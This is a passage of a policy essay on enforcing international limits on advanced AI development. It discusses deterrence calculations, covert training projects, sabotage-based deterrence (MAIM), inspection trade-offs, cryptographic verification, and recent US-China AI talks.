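Deterring someone from seeking a prize eleven times as large takes less than twice as many visits. But these figures assume that inspectors recognise every hidden site they visit. If a good disguise limited the chance of detection to 50%, the penalty would have to be at least as large as the prize, so sanctions worth 10 would not deter anyone from seeking a prize worth 500.

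### Why late detection may not deter anyone

The rule also holds only if a government caught cheating loses what it gained. A government that has already trained its model, and keeps it, has the gain whether or not it is caught. It then benefits from cheating whenever the gain is larger than the chance of detection times the penalty. With a gain of 500 and a penalty of 10, it benefits even if detection is certain. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls the discovery of a model that its owners have already trained and copied "information, not a warning".

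A state could also break an agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. With 100,000 H100s, it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues accept that this might leave other countries little time to react. They think a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, but they favor keeping the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

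Governments could not negotiate a response in 12 days. Daley wants them to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. His design includes monitoring that produces reports while a run is in progress and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity. Penalties might start with closer inspection or the loss of access to the other side's markets.

### Raise the penalty or shrink the prize?

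Under MIRI's draft agreement, the coalition would begin with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those failed, it could disrupt the project and eventually destroy its data centres. MIRI expects leaders who feared extinction to demand that a suspect state prove its innocence or lose its AI infrastructure, and to be willing to carry out the threat even if the state might retaliate.

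Such a threat is believable against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would risk nuclear war, and each would know that the other was reluctant to do so. Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a covert project succeeding against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Even a mistaken suspicion could therefore end the ban if it was strong enough.

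Under Plan A, the United States and China would raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same pace, and people everywhere could use the resulting models. A covert project would be competing with legal developers who kept improving, so it might gain little even if it succeeded. If that reduced the gain in the example from 500 to 5, a 33% chance of detection would be enough to deter the project.

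According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's planners think China would agree because it shares many American worries and would benefit from an enforced tie, since it is behind. By the same reasoning, the United States has more to lose from a tie because it is ahead. Daley points out that a country expecting a lasting monopoly has no incentive to warn its rival. The planners avoid this problem by assuming that American leaders in their scenario are wise.

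The deal might also collapse for unrelated reasons. In 2023, amid the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If Plan A collapsed in its tenth year, both countries would have more chips and much more capable AI than at the start, and a new race could end quickly.

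### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states could deter each other even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because every state would expect this, none would try. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

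A rival would start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and use missiles only as a last resort. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), each side must be able to see enough of the other's work and have the means to sabotage it for MAIM to be stable. The first condition is a serious problem with covert projects, since a rival can't sabotage a laboratory it hasn't found. MAIM is much better suited to huge data centres that are already widely known.

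The sabotage of nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea offers precedents, but the results were mixed. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sabotage. An attack can even drive a programme into hiding. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq began secret enrichment work about a year later.

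Another objection, from *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that covert sabotage may stop working as AI projects get better at keeping out hackers and spies. Rivals would then have only missiles to threaten each other with. This would be dangerously unstable, because a worried government would have to choose between bombing a data centre and doing nothing.

As a partial answer, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop a wider range of cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and to make clear in advance how they would escalate. They would put large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also think the threat of sabotage could make rivals accept inspections, in which AI systems could check for violations without revealing other secrets.

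These measures would make a confrontation over a known project less dangerous. But the owner of a covert project has no reason to build in an empty desert where satellites would notice, or to let in inspectors. Relying on sabotage also conflicts with preventing theft, because the security that keeps terrorists from stealing a model's weights also keeps out saboteurs. And because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, a government that expected sabotage might blame a rival for failures caused by its own faulty equipment.

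### Do bans favour cheats?

Many sceptics think that under any ban, honest governments would stop and dishonest ones would continue in secret and win. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument against a voluntary pause. They say that armies want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless" because each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

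The history of biological weapons supports the sceptics. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The Soviet Union then built Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme, so the ban restrained only the United States. The Soviet Union never gained any clear advantage from cheating, but a hidden AI system could be easier to use than a stock of anthrax.

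The strongest reply is that a hidden project would be much smaller and slower than an open race. On the rough calculation made earlier for Plan A, a project with 500,000 hidden H100s would need 18 years to match one year of a leading developer's progress. If other countries took six years to find it, the median for past weapons programmes, the project would have made about four months' worth of that progress. With 3 million H100s, six times as many, it would be about four times as fast. It would match one year of the leader's progress in 4.4 years and make about 16 months' worth in six years. The reply is therefore much weaker if inspectors miss even 1.5% of the chips than if they find nearly all of them.

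Without a ban, the same government could still run a secret project alongside its open ones, with far more chips and no inspectors looking for it. Under either MIRI's agreement or Plan A, the honest countries would keep their own chips and could resume work if they caught someone cheating. But if AI could already do most of the research when the ban began, four months' worth of progress might be enough. This argument also fails if someone discovers a way to build superintelligence with few chips.

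### What else would inspectors see?

Better inspections would reduce these risks, but governments have good reasons to refuse them. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. A state wants to see enough of its rival's weapons to know that the rival is complying, but the same access could show it where to strike in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reassures one side without endangering the other, and for some weapons no such level exists.

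Missiles in silos are fairly easy to monitor because they are large, stay in one place and are visible from above. Biotechnology is much harder to monitor because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and it may stand in a factory full of trade secrets.

Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and spies. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers could also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, and which buildings are used for military work. Even a series of brief compliance reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and future AI systems may infer more from the same records.

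Each side's mistrust can then increase the other's. A government that fears spying restricts access, which makes its rival less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, and the first government becomes more afraid of spying.

Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviets offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

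Privacy-preserving computation might make a compromise on AI easier to reach. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how a developer could prove that it followed the rules without showing anyone its model. During training, the developer's hardware would produce a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that identifies the code and data without revealing them. The developer would later take the code and data to a neutral data centre that both governments oversee. Computers there would check that the fingerprint matched, then run an agreed test, and only the result would leave the building. The inspecting side could also keep parts of its test secret so that the developer could not prepare for them.

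Simpler versions already work. The nonprofit OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic have run a demonstration using confidential computing, a security feature of recent Nvidia chips, in which each could inspect the code before it processed their private data. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to keep out American or Chinese government hackers. He expects a stronger system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which is far from protecting a whole inspection system against a hostile state.

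These methods also work only on chips that inspectors know about. To look for undeclared ones, inspectors have to enter suspicious buildings, and some of those will contain military secrets unrelated to AI.

### Accusing the wrong country

A state's refusal to let inspectors in is weak evidence of a covert AI project, because the state might be protecting an ordinary weapons laboratory. Other governments would also have reason to doubt an accusation based on secret intelligence, given the intelligence errors that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

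A harsher response needs better evidence. In the invented example of the quiet research groups, two independent warning signs raised the probability of a secret project to only 52%. A government that bombed on that evidence would hit an innocent group almost half the time. Asking for an inspection would do little harm if the suspicion was wrong, and governments can lift sanctions later. But if a training run could finish within weeks, governments may not have time to wait for better evidence.

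False accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose other countries would punish an innocent government 30% of the time. If the penalty is 10, the government loses 3 on average even when it obeys the rules. If it values undetected cheating at 5, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 33% to 53%.

Governments could judge an alarm better if they knew how often the monitoring system raised false ones. Daley suggests that scientists from both sides start testing such systems before negotiating positions become fixed. The Group of Scientific Experts did this with systems for detecting nuclear tests, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system later used its methods. The group's work took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

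### Countries outside an agreement, and armed groups

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined the ban, and use export controls to keep chips from those that refused. Plan A would offer other states data centres and a share of the wealth AI creates.

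Export controls have a good chance of slowing a holdout, because so few factories make advanced chips. Sanctions are less certain to change its mind. North Korea has built up a nuclear arsenal under UN sanctions that began in 2006.

Terrorists are harder to deter than governments because they have no trade to lose and may want a confrontation, so states would have to rely mainly on physically stopping them. Because of Resolution 1540, a terrorist group's weapons projects should already be crimes in most countries. Police should therefore not need a new AI law to make arrests, freeze money or have a cloud company shut down rented servers. But if the group used an open-weight model, any member who was still free could download it again, so police would achieve more by finding the people and the dangerous materials than by shutting down servers.

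The authorities would also have to act without warning. Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway after learning that the police were about to raid its buildings.

If a terrorist group operates in a country whose government cannot or will not act, other states must choose between pressuring that government and attacking its territory. The risk of a major war is lower than when confronting a nuclear power, but those states are also less likely to have good information about what the group has.

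### What have the United States and China agreed?

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Biden. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, during President Xi's visit to Washington, they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The United States calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in its statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence.

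US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. But neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

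Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), although the United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. The same day, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

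A day later, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Neither government has published a limit on training, chips or research that the other could verify. If one suspected the other of running a hidden data centre, it could raise the matter in the dialogue or through the incident channel, but nothing they have published would oblige the other to answer or to allow an inspection.
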